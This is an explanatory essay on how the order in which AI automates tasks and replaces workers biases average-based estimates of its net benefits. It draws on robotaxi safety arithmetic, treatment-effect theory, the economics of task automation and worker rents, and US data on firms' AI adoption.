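# Whose Work AI Replaces First, and What That Does to Estimates of Its Net Benefits

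## What does a benefit estimate based on averages assume?

A benefit estimate for AI automation is a figure for what society gains when an AI system takes over work that people used to do. The gain may be measured in crashes avoided, tumours found, customer calls resolved per hour or growth in national output. An analyst usually measures how well the AI does the work, looks up how well people do it on average, and multiplies the difference by the amount of work the AI will take over.

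The multiplication is only right if the work AI takes over is, on average, like all work of its kind, and there is little reason to expect that. A robotaxi ride might replace a trip with a careful taxi driver, a trip with a drunk friend at the wheel, a bus ride or an evening at home, and the safety gain differs each time. The effect on the estimate depends on the numbers and is sometimes very small. Calculating it takes a few terms from labour economics and a little algebra.

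### Tasks, benchmarks and counterfactuals

Labour economists break work down into tasks. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and distinguishes it from a skill, which is a worker's capability for doing tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks. A taxi driver, for example, steers, lifts suitcases, takes payment and cleans the back seat. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) describes an occupation as a combination of jobs whose bundles differ. Because AI takes over tasks, an average for a whole occupation can be a poor guide to the part that AI has taken over.

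The bundling also affects the size of the gains. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models a job as a bundle of tasks that can't be traded outside the particular worker and firm, and allows workers to differ in how easily they shift effort between tasks. If an AI system writes a nurse's notes, the hospital gains much more when the nurse can spend the freed hour with patients than when that hour is split into periods too short to use.

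Automation means AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means it helps a person who still does the task. Autor's example is airport check-in technology, which does both. It hands out boarding passes and assigns seats in place of gate agents, and it also helps the agents find alternative flights quickly. According to *Tasks at Work* (2026), early models of wage inequality treated every technology as augmentation, so in those models technology favouring skilled workers always raised the real wages of unskilled workers too. Autor describes how automation can instead lower some workers' wages even as total output rises, because workers who lose their tasks to a machine crowd into other tasks that suit them less well.

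Evidence about augmentation is a poor guide to the effects of automation. *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* observes that experiments on AI at work mostly capture workers whom AI helps, so they provide less evidence about workers it replaces. When AI helps a driver brake, the driver's skill still affects the result, but when AI does the driving, that skill no longer matters to the result and the gain depends entirely on how good the replaced driver was.

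The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI. A robotaxi passenger, for example, might have ridden with a human driver, taken the bus or not made the trip. Nobody observes the counterfactual. *From LATE to MTE* (Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues, 2015), an introduction to methods for evaluating policies, uses college as an example. Each person either went or didn't, so one of the two possible wages is always missing. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to describe the counterfactual as "business as usual". It warns them that this does not mean doing nothing, because people and organisations would go on pursuing their aims by other means. It also separates deadweight, the outcomes that would have happened anyway, from additionality, the outcomes that a project adds. If drunk driving was already declining in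 a city, part of the fall in crashes after robotaxis arrive is deadweight. An official who exaggerates the costs and risks of business as usual makes the proposal look better than it is.

In practice analysts estimate the counterfactual with a human benchmark, the human error or crash rate with which they compare an AI system. The robotaxi company Waymo, for instance, compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas at an average benchmark rate. People dispute these benchmarks because they are guesses. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) discusses a New York report that instead compares Waymos with the city's professional ride-hail drivers and finds that the Waymos do worse.

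Net benefit is the gain in output, safety or quality minus the cost of the AI, the losses of displaced workers and any new harm. An AI system that saves a call centre $100,000 a year in wages, costs $60,000 to run and leaves the people it displaced $30,000 worse off has a net benefit of $10,000. The UK government's guidance uses a similar calculation for public projects, subtracting social costs from social benefits after discounting both for time. It includes effects on society as a whole, not only on the organisation running the project.

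### The arithmetic

In a hypothetical country with three kinds of driver, an AI has 1.0 crashes per million miles wherever it drives. The gain from switching a million miles from a human driver to the AI is that driver's crash rate minus 1.0.

| Who drives now | Share of all miles | Crashes per million miles | Gain from switching to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional drivers | 20% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
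| Ordinary drivers | 70% | 3 | 2 |
| Dangerous drivers | 10% | 14 | 13 |
| All drivers | 100% | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Write $p_i$ for each type's share of all miles, $s_i$ for its share of the miles that AI has taken over, and $g_i$ for the gain from switching it. The average-based estimate weights the gains by $p$, and the realised gain weights them by $s$:

$$\text{average-based estimate} = \sum_i p_i g_i \qquad\qquad \text{realised gain} = \sum_i s_i g_i$$

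The average-based estimate is 2.8 crashes avoided per million miles, a 74% cut. If robotaxis replace only taxis, every mile the AI drives is one that a professional would have driven. The actual gain is then 0.5, a 33% cut, and the estimate is more than five times the actual gain. If ordinary and dangerous drivers give up their cars instead, with half the replaced miles coming from each group, the gain is 7.5, an 88% cut, and the estimate is little more than a third of the actual gain. The AI has the same safety record in both cases, so the difference comes from which drivers it replaces.

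In this example, dangerous drivers cover a tenth of the miles but account for 1.3 of the average gain of 2.8, or nearly half. An analyst who quotes 2.8 implicitly assumes that the AI will replace these drivers in proportion to the miles they drive.

To see exactly when the two sums differ, subtract one from the other:

$$\sum_i s_i g_i - \sum_i p_i g_i = \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{s_i}{p_i} - 1\right) g_i = \mathrm{Cov}_p\!\left(\frac{s}{p},\, g\right)$$

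The ratio $s_i/p_i$ measures how over-represented a type of work is among the replaced work. It is 1 if the type makes up the same share of replaced work as of work overall, 5 if its share of replaced work is five times as large, and 0 if AI has replaced none of it. Weighted by $p$, the ratio averages 1, because the shares $s_i$ add up to one. The middle expression is therefore a covariance, the weighted average of each type's deviation from the mean ratio times its gain. The covariance is positive when over-represented work has large gains and negative when it has small ones.

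If AI replaces only professionals, the ratios are 5, 0 and 0. The sum is then (0.2 × 4 × 0.5) − (0.7 × 2) − (0.1 × 13) = −2.3, which matches the drop from 2.8 to 0.5.

Statisticians know this result from medicine and social policy, where "treatment" takes the place of AI. Tian, Yang and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies*, state that the mean effect on those who got the treatment, minus the mean effect on everyone, equals the covariance between a person's gain and chance of treatment, divided by the average chance. This is the same as the formula above, since a type's chance of being replaced divided by the average chance is $s_i/p_i$. They credit the result to earlier work by Ding. In their surgery example, the covariance is probably positive because doctors may be more likely to operate on patients in worse condition, who may also have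 more to gain. If a coin toss decided who had surgery, the covariance would be zero.

Averages don't always mislead when gains vary, though people often conclude that they do. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviews trials in which gains varied a great deal. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with most of the gain going to less experienced and less skilled agents. Lobentanzer concludes that average figures misrepresent the benefit to any specific user, team or organisation. That is plainly right for a single user, but an average can still give the right total over many users, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel unless uptake is correlated with gain. Uptake varies enough that it could be. In a trial with 238 physicians that Lobentanzer also reviews,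 those who had an AI note-taker used it in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of them never used it.

AI adoption can be correlated with gains even if nobody chooses work for AI based on the size of the gain. Cornelissen and colleagues note that it is enough for people to select on characteristics related to gains. A robotaxi firm might pick a city for its dry weather and high taxi fares without considering how badly the locals drive. If people in dry, expensive cities happen to drive better than others, the covariance between adoption and gains is still negative.

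An estimate based on averages can be nearly right even when the replaced mix is unrepresentative. If 38% of the replaced miles came from professionals, 50% from ordinary drivers and 12% from dangerous ones, the gain would be 2.75, because the extra professionals lower it and the extra dangerous drivers raise it. Finding that robotaxis draw heavily on taxi passengers is therefore not enough to show that the average-based estimate is too high.

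The identity covers only work that somebody was already doing. Some robotaxi trips are new, meaning the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home. These trips replace no human driving, so their safety gain is 0 minus 1.0, or −1.0 per million miles. If a fifth of the AI's miles were new and the rest replaced human miles in proportion, the gain per million AI miles would fall from 2.8 to about 2.0. That figure counts only crashes. The new trips presumably have value to their passengers, which also belongs in the net benefit.

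Because $g$ can stand for any gain an analyst measures, the covariance for net benefit can differ from the one for safety. Replacing a professional driver avoids few crashes but saves a wage and may put somebody out of work, whereas replacing a dangerous motorist avoids many crashes and eliminates no job. For the same mix of replaced miles, an estimate based on averages could therefore be too high for safety and too low for labour costs.

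### Why the gain varies

In the example so far, the AI drives equally well everywhere, so $g$ varies only because the human drivers differ. Real gains also vary because the AI does some of the work better than the rest. Cornelissen and colleagues separate the same two sources of variation in the gains from college. If college brings everyone up to a common level, those who would have done worst without it gain most. Gains can also differ because some students learn more from the same teaching or attend better colleges.

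A small change to the invented AI shows why the distinction matters. Its rate is now 0.5 on the well-mapped city streets where professionals work, 1.0 on ordinary drivers' routes, and 2.0 on the dark rural roads where dangerous drivers drive most of their miles. Its average over all miles is still 1.0 and the average gain is still 2.8, but the gain on professionals' miles rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and the gain on dangerous drivers' miles falls from 13 to 12.

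Now suppose that the AI has driven only in the city, where its recorded crash rate is 0.5. An analyst who subtracts that from the national human average of 3.8 gets a gain of 3.3, but the true gain on the miles the AI drove was 1.0. The analyst has made two errors, using a human rate that includes drivers outside the city and applying the AI's rate on easy streets to all streets. Correcting only the human rate would leave the forecast for rural roads too optimistic.

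### Three effects that separate as adoption spreads

The average effect (in economics, the average treatment effect) is the mean gain if AI took over all the work. The effect on the replaced (the average treatment effect on the treated) is the mean gain over the work that AI has taken over. The marginal effect (the marginal treatment effect) is the gain from the next piece of work to switch to AI. Cornelissen and colleagues credit a 1985 paper by Heckman and Robb with an early statement that the average effect and the effect on the treated answer different policy questions.

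In the driving example, with the AI's rate back at 1.0 everywhere, the average effect stays at 2.8 no matter how many miles have switched. The other two depend on the order in which drivers switch. The table shows the results when professionals switch first, then ordinary drivers, then dangerous drivers, and when the order is reversed.

| Share of miles switched | Professionals first: effect on the replaced | Professionals first: marginal effect | Dangerous drivers first: effect on the replaced | Dangerous drivers first: marginal effect |
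|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 13 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 95% | 2.3 | 13 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 2.8 | none left | 2.8 | none left |

One of these orders takes the smallest gains first and the other the largest, so any other order gives an effect on the replaced between the two. An average-based estimate is least reliable early in adoption, when people most want one. At 5% adoption the effect can be anywhere from 0.5 to 13, so the estimate is close to useless as a guide to what has been achieved so far. By 95% the range has narrowed to between 2.3 and 2.9.

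Future gains can't be inferred from past gains alone, even when the past gains are measured well. When half the miles have been switched, the effect on the replaced is three times as large in one order as in the other, yet the next mile yields a gain of 2 in both. If professionals are replaced first and 95% of miles have been switched, a careful study of all the driving replaced so far would find an average gain of 2.3, while the remaining miles would yield 13 each. Tian and colleagues give the general rule that the average effect always lies between the effect on the treated and the effect on the untreated. A disappointing first fleet of robotaxis could therefore still be followed by a large eventual gain, while a very successful one may already have replaced the driving where the gains are largest.

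The effect an analyst needs depends on the decision. To audit last year's robotaxis, an analyst needs the effect on the replaced. A regulator deciding whether to admit them to one more city needs the marginal effect, or something close to it. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports robotaxi enthusiasts' claim that the technology will save tens of thousands of lives a year. That claim is about replacing a large part of all driving, so the average effect is the natural starting point for assessing it. An estimate made for one of these decisions can be misleading when used for another.

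The differences can also be large in real data. Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, studied how much college raised the wages of 1,747 white American men from a survey that began in 1979. Using a conventional method, they estimated a return of about 9.5% for each year of college. The return was only about 1.5% for the students whom a small expansion would draw in, if it raised everyone's chance of attending by the same proportion. It was lower because the men most inclined to attend gained the most, and most of them already attended. In one version of the model, the return for each year of college ranged from a gain of about 29% for the men most drawn to college to a loss of about 16% for the least drawn. Carneiro and colleagues argue that a cost-benefit analysis of a small expansion should use the return for the students it would draw in.

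We would expect returns to fall in this way when the people who choose also collect the gain, as students do when they pay for college and keep the wages. Automation often lacks this link. A passenger chooses a robotaxi for its price or convenience, but part of the safety gain goes to pedestrians and people in other cars, who have no say in the choice. The driver whose replacement would prevent the most crashes may have no interest in giving up driving. So the marginal effect of automation could rise with adoption, even though the return to college fell. The algebra can't determine whether it rises or falls. That depends on what makes a piece of work cheap, feasible and attractive to automate.

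## Why does automation reach some work before other work?

Firms automate mostly to cut costs, so which work they automate first depends largely on what the work costs. Economists analyse the choice with the task model, in which a firm assigns each of its many tasks to a worker or a machine. *Tasks at Work* traces the model to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira, in which economies grow because inventions move production from labour to capital. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a version of it to study inequality. They argued that computers replace people in routine work, which a programmer can reduce to step-by-step instructions, and help people whose work is solving problems. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added new tasks to the model, which create work for people while automation removes it.

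### The cost test

Suppose a worker earns $w$ an hour and completes $\psi$ units of a task in that time. Each unit then costs the firm $w/\psi$ in labour. If a machine costs $c$ per unit, the firm automates when

$$c < \frac{w}{\psi}$$

A clerk who earns $24 an hour and processes 12 invoices an hour costs the firm $2 per invoice. The firm replaces the clerk with software that costs $1.50 per invoice, but not with software that costs $2.50.

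Under this test, if machine costs fall by the same percentage for every task, firms automate first where the machine is cheapest relative to labour. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Hourly wage | Units per hour | Labour cost per unit | Machine cost per unit | Fall in machine cost before firms switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing an invoice | $24 | 12 | $2 | $1.50 | none |
| Inspecting a roof | $40 | 2 | $20 | $25 | 20% |
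| Cleaning a hotel room | $18 | 2 | $9 | $45 | 80% |

The roof inspector earns the most, but the clerk is replaced first because the software is so cheap. The cleaner is replaced last, although cleaning a room takes less training than inspecting a roof. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) show more generally that if unskilled wages are low and machines for the simplest tasks are expensive, people keep those tasks and machines take over tasks of medium complexity. Minimum wages make this pattern less likely.

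The quality of the work matters in this test only if it affects the firm's costs. A slow clerk has a low $\psi$, so the firm saves more by replacing that clerk than a fast one. A taxi driver who frightens cyclists may cost the taxi company nothing until there is a crash. A robotaxi company looking to cut labour costs will start with paid drivers, however safely they drive.

The cost test therefore determines the sign of the covariance between adoption and gains only for the firm's own saving, where it is positive. Firms skip tasks where a machine would cost more than a worker, so the tasks they automate save them more than the average task would. An estimate that averages over all tasks understates that saving.

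### Volume, checking and regulation

The test so far leaves out the cost of getting a machine ready for a task. If a firm has to spend a fixed amount $F$ on training and testing an AI system, and needs $N$ units of the task, it automates when

$$\frac{F}{N} + c < \frac{w}{\psi}$$

Suppose a camera system for spotting damaged packaging costs $300,000 to set up and $0.50 per hundred packages to run, while a human inspector costs $2 per hundred. The firm breaks even after 20 million packages. A large food manufacturer might inspect that many in a year, but a local bakery never will.

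In computer vision, the effect of scale seems to be large. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model with fixed costs estimated from an experiment in adapting vision systems to new tasks. In their model, scale explains about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's cost advantage over people. They project that only 23% of US firms will have automated work with computer vision by 2035, but that those firms will account for 60% of employment.

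Accuracy also costs money. According to Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so it is often cheapest to have AI do part of a task and a person do the rest. They examined 420 visual tasks across 263 occupations and asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurate each task has to be. If every firm had to develop its own system, only about 11% of the pay for those tasks would be for work worth automating. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) put the share at 23%, so I would not rely on the exact figure.

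In Li and colleagues' model, the share rises sharply when one supplier develops a system and sells it to every firm with the same task. General-purpose language models are similar, since millions of users split the cost of training them. So volume within a single firm probably matters less for office work than for a camera on a production line.

Somebody usually has to check what the AI produces, and that takes paid time. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula for the time involved. If a worker spends $t^M$ minutes on each attempt, instructing the AI and checking the result, and an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the expected time is $t^M/q$. Using AI saves time when this is less than $t^H$, the time the worker would take without it.

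Suppose two tasks each take 30 minutes by hand, and a worker using AI checks each attempt and reruns the AI until it succeeds. The expected time is then the checking time divided by the AI's success rate. On the first task, the AI succeeds half the time and checking takes 6 minutes, so the expected time is 12 minutes. On the second, it succeeds 80% of the time but checking takes 25 minutes, so the expected time is about 31 minutes and the worker is better off without it. The firm therefore uses AI for the task that the AI does worse. This formula assumes that the worker catches every failure. Where people miss errors, a firm can automate work that looks easy to check and lose quality without noticing.

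Regulation can slow automation or encourage it. If the law requires a pharmacist to approve every prescription, a pharmacy that uses a machine must still pay for the pharmacist's time. A law can also ban the machine outright. But Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, list licensing among the reasons why some jobs pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. By raising wages, a licensing rule can give firms more reason to automate whatever parts of the job the law allows.

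### Why neighbouring steps go together

The cost test treats each task separately, but in practice AI often does several steps in a row. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist can check the report alone. They call such a run of steps an AI chain. Its expected time is the checking time for the last step divided by the probability that every step succeeds:

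$$\frac{t^M_{\text{last}}}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_{\text{last}}}$$

A firm can end up automating a step that a person does faster if that step is part of a chain. Suppose a data scientist takes 10 minutes to find data by hand. Checking the AI's work takes 12 minutes, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time, so the expected time with AI is 13.3 minutes and the data scientist does the step by hand. Writing the report takes an hour by hand but 16.7 minutes with AI (15 minutes of checking, with the same success rate). If the data scientist decides on each step separately, finding the data by hand and writing the report with AI take 26.7 minutes in total.

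If the AI finds the data and writes the report in one go, both steps succeed 81% of the time and the data scientist checks only the report. The expected time falls to 18.5 minutes. The data scientist is quicker at finding data, but doing it by hand would interrupt the AI's chain of steps. It would be worth doing by hand only if the AI's success rate at finding data fell below about 63%.

Chains also make automation advance in jumps. Several small improvements in AI may change nothing, and then one more may make a longer chain the cheapest option, so that several steps switch to AI at once. That improvement can bring a far larger gain than the one before it.

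The evidence for chains comes from the revised paper, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Demirer and colleagues matched about 18,000 tasks in 872 US occupations with records of what people use the AI model Claude for, and had a GPT model list each occupation's tasks in the order workers would do them. The tasks people gave to Claude were next to each other more often than they typically would be in a random order. AI was about 12 percentage points more likely to do a task for each immediately neighbouring task it also did. This difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when tasks were compared within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity.

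The arrangement of tasks also affects how much people use AI's abilities. Economists use "exposure" to mean the degree to which current AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Sales engineers, history teachers and supervisors of firefighters each have 25 tasks in the data, 32% of them exposed. AI does a larger share of the work where the exposed tasks are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a lecturer can hand research, examples and slides to AI as a block, while a tutor does the same things between responses to a student.

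This evidence is only suggestive, and the researchers don't claim that automating one step causes the next to be automated. AI may be good at neighbouring tasks simply because they resemble each other. The usage data cover one company's product, and the researchers had to count a task as manual whenever they had no usable record of it. Still, the drop from 12 points to about 5 suggests that similarity explains much of the pattern, but perhaps not all of it.

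Chains of tasks make it harder to tell who loses work. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows that the way firms bundle tasks can protect a senior job while eliminating the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. For example, a lawyer who gets case summaries from AI may keep a job while a paralegal loses one. A survey of AI users would miss the paralegal's job loss.

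### So-so automation

A machine can pass the cost test and still save very little. Economists call this so-so automation. Suppose a firm pays $20 an hour for a million hours of work a year, or about 500 full-time jobs. A machine that does the work for $19 an hour eliminates those jobs and saves $1 million a year, while one that does it for $5 an hour eliminates the same jobs and saves $15 million.

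The saving per lost job is $2,000 a year with the $19 machine and $30,000 with the $5 one. The cheaper machine leaves far more money to spend on other things, and some of that spending creates jobs. *Tasks at Work* argues more generally that automation always reduces labour's share of income, and that it can change the distribution of wages a great deal while raising productivity only a little.

If machine prices fall gradually, most automation is so-so when it happens. Suppose the price falls from $25 to $5 over ten years. The firm switches when the price drops just below $20, so all 500 people lose their jobs while the firm saves almost nothing. The savings come over the following years, as the machine gets cheaper. In *Tasks at Work*, improvements in machines at work they already do always raise real wages, because they displace nobody. An economist who studied the firm in the year of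 the switch would correctly find large job losses and a negligible benefit for that year.

Sometimes a new AI model can do a task that no earlier machine could do at any price. The cost of automating that task may then drop suddenly to a few cents, and the firm gets nearly the whole saving at once. Exposure measures can't distinguish this case from the $19 machine, because they record whether AI could do the work or speed it up, not how much money it would save.

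### When the wage is more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere

In the example with the $19 machine, society is at least slightly better off as long as the displaced workers go on to produce $20 an hour elsewhere. That $20 is their opportunity cost, meaning what they would produce in the next-best use of their time. Many people earn more than their opportunity cost in their current job. An employer may pay extra so that staff work hard and don't leave, a union may have bargained for higher pay, or a licence may keep competitors out. The excess is called a worker rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo don't count extra pay for scarce skills or for unpleasant or dangerous work as rent.

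Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a job that a machine can do for $25, and would produce $20 an hour elsewhere. The firm automates and saves $5 an hour. The worker moves to a $20 job and loses $10 an hour. Society loses $5 an hour because it uses $25 of resources to run the machine and gains $20 of work elsewhere.

| Machine cost per hour of work | Firm's saving | Worker's loss | Society's gain |
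|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | no automation | none | none |
| $25 | $5 | $10 | −$5 |
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $12 | $18 | $10 | $8 |

Automation is inefficient whenever the machine costs less than the wage but more than the opportunity cost. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's notation, slightly simplified, a group of similar workers has a base wage $w$, and task $x$ pays $\mu_x$ times that wage. The group's average multiple over the tasks it still does is $\bar\mu$. With $\psi_x$ for the workers' output per hour and $c_x$ for the machine's cost per unit, the condition is

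$$\frac{w\,\mu_x}{\psi_x} \;>\; c_x \;>\; \frac{w\,\bar\mu}{\psi_x}$$

The left side is what the firm pays for a unit of labour, and the right side is what that labour would produce if the workers spread across the group's other tasks. In the example, the three terms are 30, 25 and 20.

Society loses when an overpaid job disappears because the worker moves to a job where they add less. Firms hire until another worker adds only as much as the wage, so a firm that has to pay $30 an hour stops hiring while each worker still adds $30 an hour. Firms therefore already employ too few people in high-rent jobs, and automation leaves even fewer there.

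Firms also have a reason to automate these jobs first. Suppose the same kind of worker does two tasks equally well, one paying $30 and the other $20, and a machine could do either for the same price. As that price falls from $35, the firm automates the $30 task long before the $20 one. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove more generally that even if inventors are no more likely to invent machines for high-rent tasks than for others, the tasks firms choose to automate have higher rents, on average, than all the tasks done by that group of workers.

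An estimate based on averages misses all of this loss. If automation hit a representative sample of a group's jobs, the displaced workers would on average move to jobs that paid as well as the ones they had lost, and the gains and losses in rents would cancel. In the model, the loss arises because the automated jobs are not a representative sample. In an interview for Dizikes's *Study* (2026), an MIT News article, Acemoglu put the conclusion this way: "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." Managers can cause this just by comparing prices, even if they don't intend to take away anybody's premium.

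### The evidence from 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the theory on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. To estimate the share of tasks each group lost, they measured how much of the fall in labour's share of income in 49 industries could be explained by robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They then divided the losses among the groups according to who did the routine jobs. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

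Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents in two ways. One was to compare wages within each group. In their theory, the lowest-paid members of a group earn no rents, so automation can lower their pay only by reducing demand for the whole group. Better-paid members can also lose a rent, except perhaps at the very top, where some people hold jobs that no machine can do. Wages should therefore fall most in the upper middle of each group, and they did. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of the group and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. After allowing for other influences, they calculate from the extra fall that the lost jobs had paid 37% above opportunity cost, or 28% when they also adjust for working conditions.

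The other way was to track moves between jobs. They ranked jobs by several stand-ins for rents and checked whether the groups most affected by automation had moved towards lower-ranked ones. The implied rent was 39% when they used pay differences between industries and occupations, and 20% when they used the pay that people lost after a layoff. They also used two measures of quit rates, which gave 28% and 45%. They reasoned that people rarely leave a job that pays a rent, whereas extra pay for danger only makes up for the danger and gives no special reason to stay. Their central estimate is 35%.

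They then estimated automation's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Cost savings from automation raised US TFP by 3% over the 36 years, but lost rents offset 60% to 90% of that, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3%. US TFP rose by about 30% in total over the same period, so by this estimate nearly all the growth came from other kinds of technology.

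A short calculation shows how a 35% rent can produce such a large offset. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation cut the cost of a task by 30%, a figure they take from research on industrial robots. A worker with an opportunity cost of $20 and a 35% rent earns $27, and a machine that is 30% cheaper costs $18.90. The firm saves $8.10 and the worker loses the $7 rent, which is 86% of the saving. Their full model, which also includes competition between displaced workers and other workers, gives 90%.

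In the same calculation, the result is sensitive to the size of the rent. With a rent of 20%, the worker's loss is 56% of the saving, close to the lower end of their 60% to 90% range. With a rent of 50%, the loss is larger than the saving, and TFP falls in their model too, by about 0.5%. Their range corresponds to rents between 20% and 35%, but one of their estimates was as high as 45%, at which the loss would offset roughly all of the saving.

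The assumed saving of 30% matters just as much, and the evidence for it is weaker, because the assumption applies a figure for factory robots to every industry. If machines had cut costs by 60%, the firm in the example would save $16.20 and the worker would still lose $7, which offsets 43% of the saving. If an AI system does $27 of work for $1, the worker's loss offsets 27% of the saving and society gains $19. Lost rents can cause a net loss when automation is so-so, but not when it is very cheap.

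### Does the result hold for AI?

The theory treats rents as fixed, but they may not be. Suppose that when the $25 machine becomes available, the workers who earn $30 offer to stay for $24. The firm is better off keeping them, nobody moves to less productive work, and the only effect is that $6 an hour passes from the workers to the firm. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result fails if workers and firms bargain efficiently like this. They argue that this rarely happened, because their estimates from job moves are close to their estimates from wages. If firms had cut pay instead, wages would have fallen without people changing jobs. That is a fair argument, but their estimates from job moves range from 19% to 45%, which is wide enough that firms could also have cut pay a good deal.

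Firms may already be adjusting pay. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) used job records for 138 million US workers to study what happened after ChatGPT appeared. Average wages at firms more exposed to automation fell by 4.5% relative to less exposed firms, and starting pay in new junior and mid-level positions fell by about 6%. Average wages don't show whether these firms pay less for the same jobs or have shifted hiring towards worse-paid jobs. If they pay less for the same jobs, rents are more flexible than the theory assumes, and AI will cause less inefficient automation. A shift in hiring would fit the theory well.

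The estimates of rents also have problems. Pay differences between industries may reflect skills that census data don't record. People who earn less after a layoff may have had know-how that was valuable only at their old firm, and losing the use of it is a real loss of output but not a rent. The adjustment for working conditions uses a survey from 1977. The stand-ins have different weaknesses, so I find it reassuring that they all point in the same direction, but the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, which is less reassuring.

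Acemoglu and Restrepo find some signs that the loss of rents was greatest early in the period and weakened later, as expected if firms automated the highest-rent jobs first. A forecast for the next generation of factory robots should therefore probably assume rents below 35%. Generative AI, which came after the period ended, is different because it reaches office and professional jobs that earlier machines did not, and firms have not yet had a chance to automate the highest-rent jobs among them.

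The most serious difficulty is working out why a job pays well. In the earlier example, the worker earns $30 an hour and the machine costs $25. If the worker has a scarce skill and would produce $30 an hour at another firm, society gains $5 from replacing them. It also gains $5 if $10 of the wage makes up for danger, because the worker gives up the extra pay and the danger together. If that $10 is a rent, society loses $5. The firm makes the same decision in all three cases because it compares the same two prices.

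### Do white-collar jobs carry rents?

Some college-educated workers probably earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, judging by the earlier wave of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the jobs lost to machines between 1980 and 2016 paid similar rents to college-educated and other workers, although college-educated workers lost far fewer jobs. Licensing, which they count as a source of rents, is common in law, medicine and accountancy. But scarce knowledge is also an obvious explanation for high pay in those professions, and if it is the right one, automating their work would bring larger net benefits than if the high pay came from rents.

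Recent wage data are consistent with both explanations. A paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports that wage growth after 2022 slowed most in the occupations most exposed to AI, which employ a disproportionate share of graduates. By 2026, full exposure was associated with wages 8% to 9% lower than no exposure. This accounts for about 28% of the fall in the college wage premium since 2022, though the researchers don't claim that AI caused it. Wages would fall this way if AI were pushing graduates out of jobs that paid rents, or if it were making a scarce skill plentiful. In the second case, graduates lose income but society gains cheaper expertise.

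Quit rates from before 2022 could help separate the two. If people in exposed occupations rarely quit even though they could have earned as much elsewhere, their jobs probably paid rents. Quit rates would be more informative than these workers' pay after AI arrived, because AI may have lowered the value of their skills at every firm at once.

The answer matters more when AI costs nearly as much as the worker. Suppose an exposed job pays $27 an hour and AI can do the work for $5, including the cost of checking. Society gains $22 an hour if the job pays no rent and $15 if it pays a rent of 35%, so automating it is worthwhile either way. If slow checking raises the full cost to $22, society gains $5 an hour without the rent but loses $2 with it.

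## Which firms and workers take up AI first?

Much of the cost of setting up an AI system is fixed, so we would expect large firms to adopt first, and in the United States they have. The main evidence comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which firms report whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. This measure does not distinguish a firm where one manager drafted an advert with a chatbot from one that automated its whole call centre.

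### Firms

About 25.0% of US employers reported using AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau had just changed its question to ask about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI, but the rate hardly moved.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged AI use by firm size across the six surveys up to early October. The rate was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and between 21% and 24% for every group with fewer than 50. Firms with one to four employees used AI slightly more than firms with five to nineteen, which fixed costs can't explain. But a chatbot subscription has almost no fixed cost, and a very small firm needs only one keen owner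 to adopt it.

AI use varies about as much by industry as by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the May 2026 rate at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally.

The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers at those firms, because large firms employ so many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common function.

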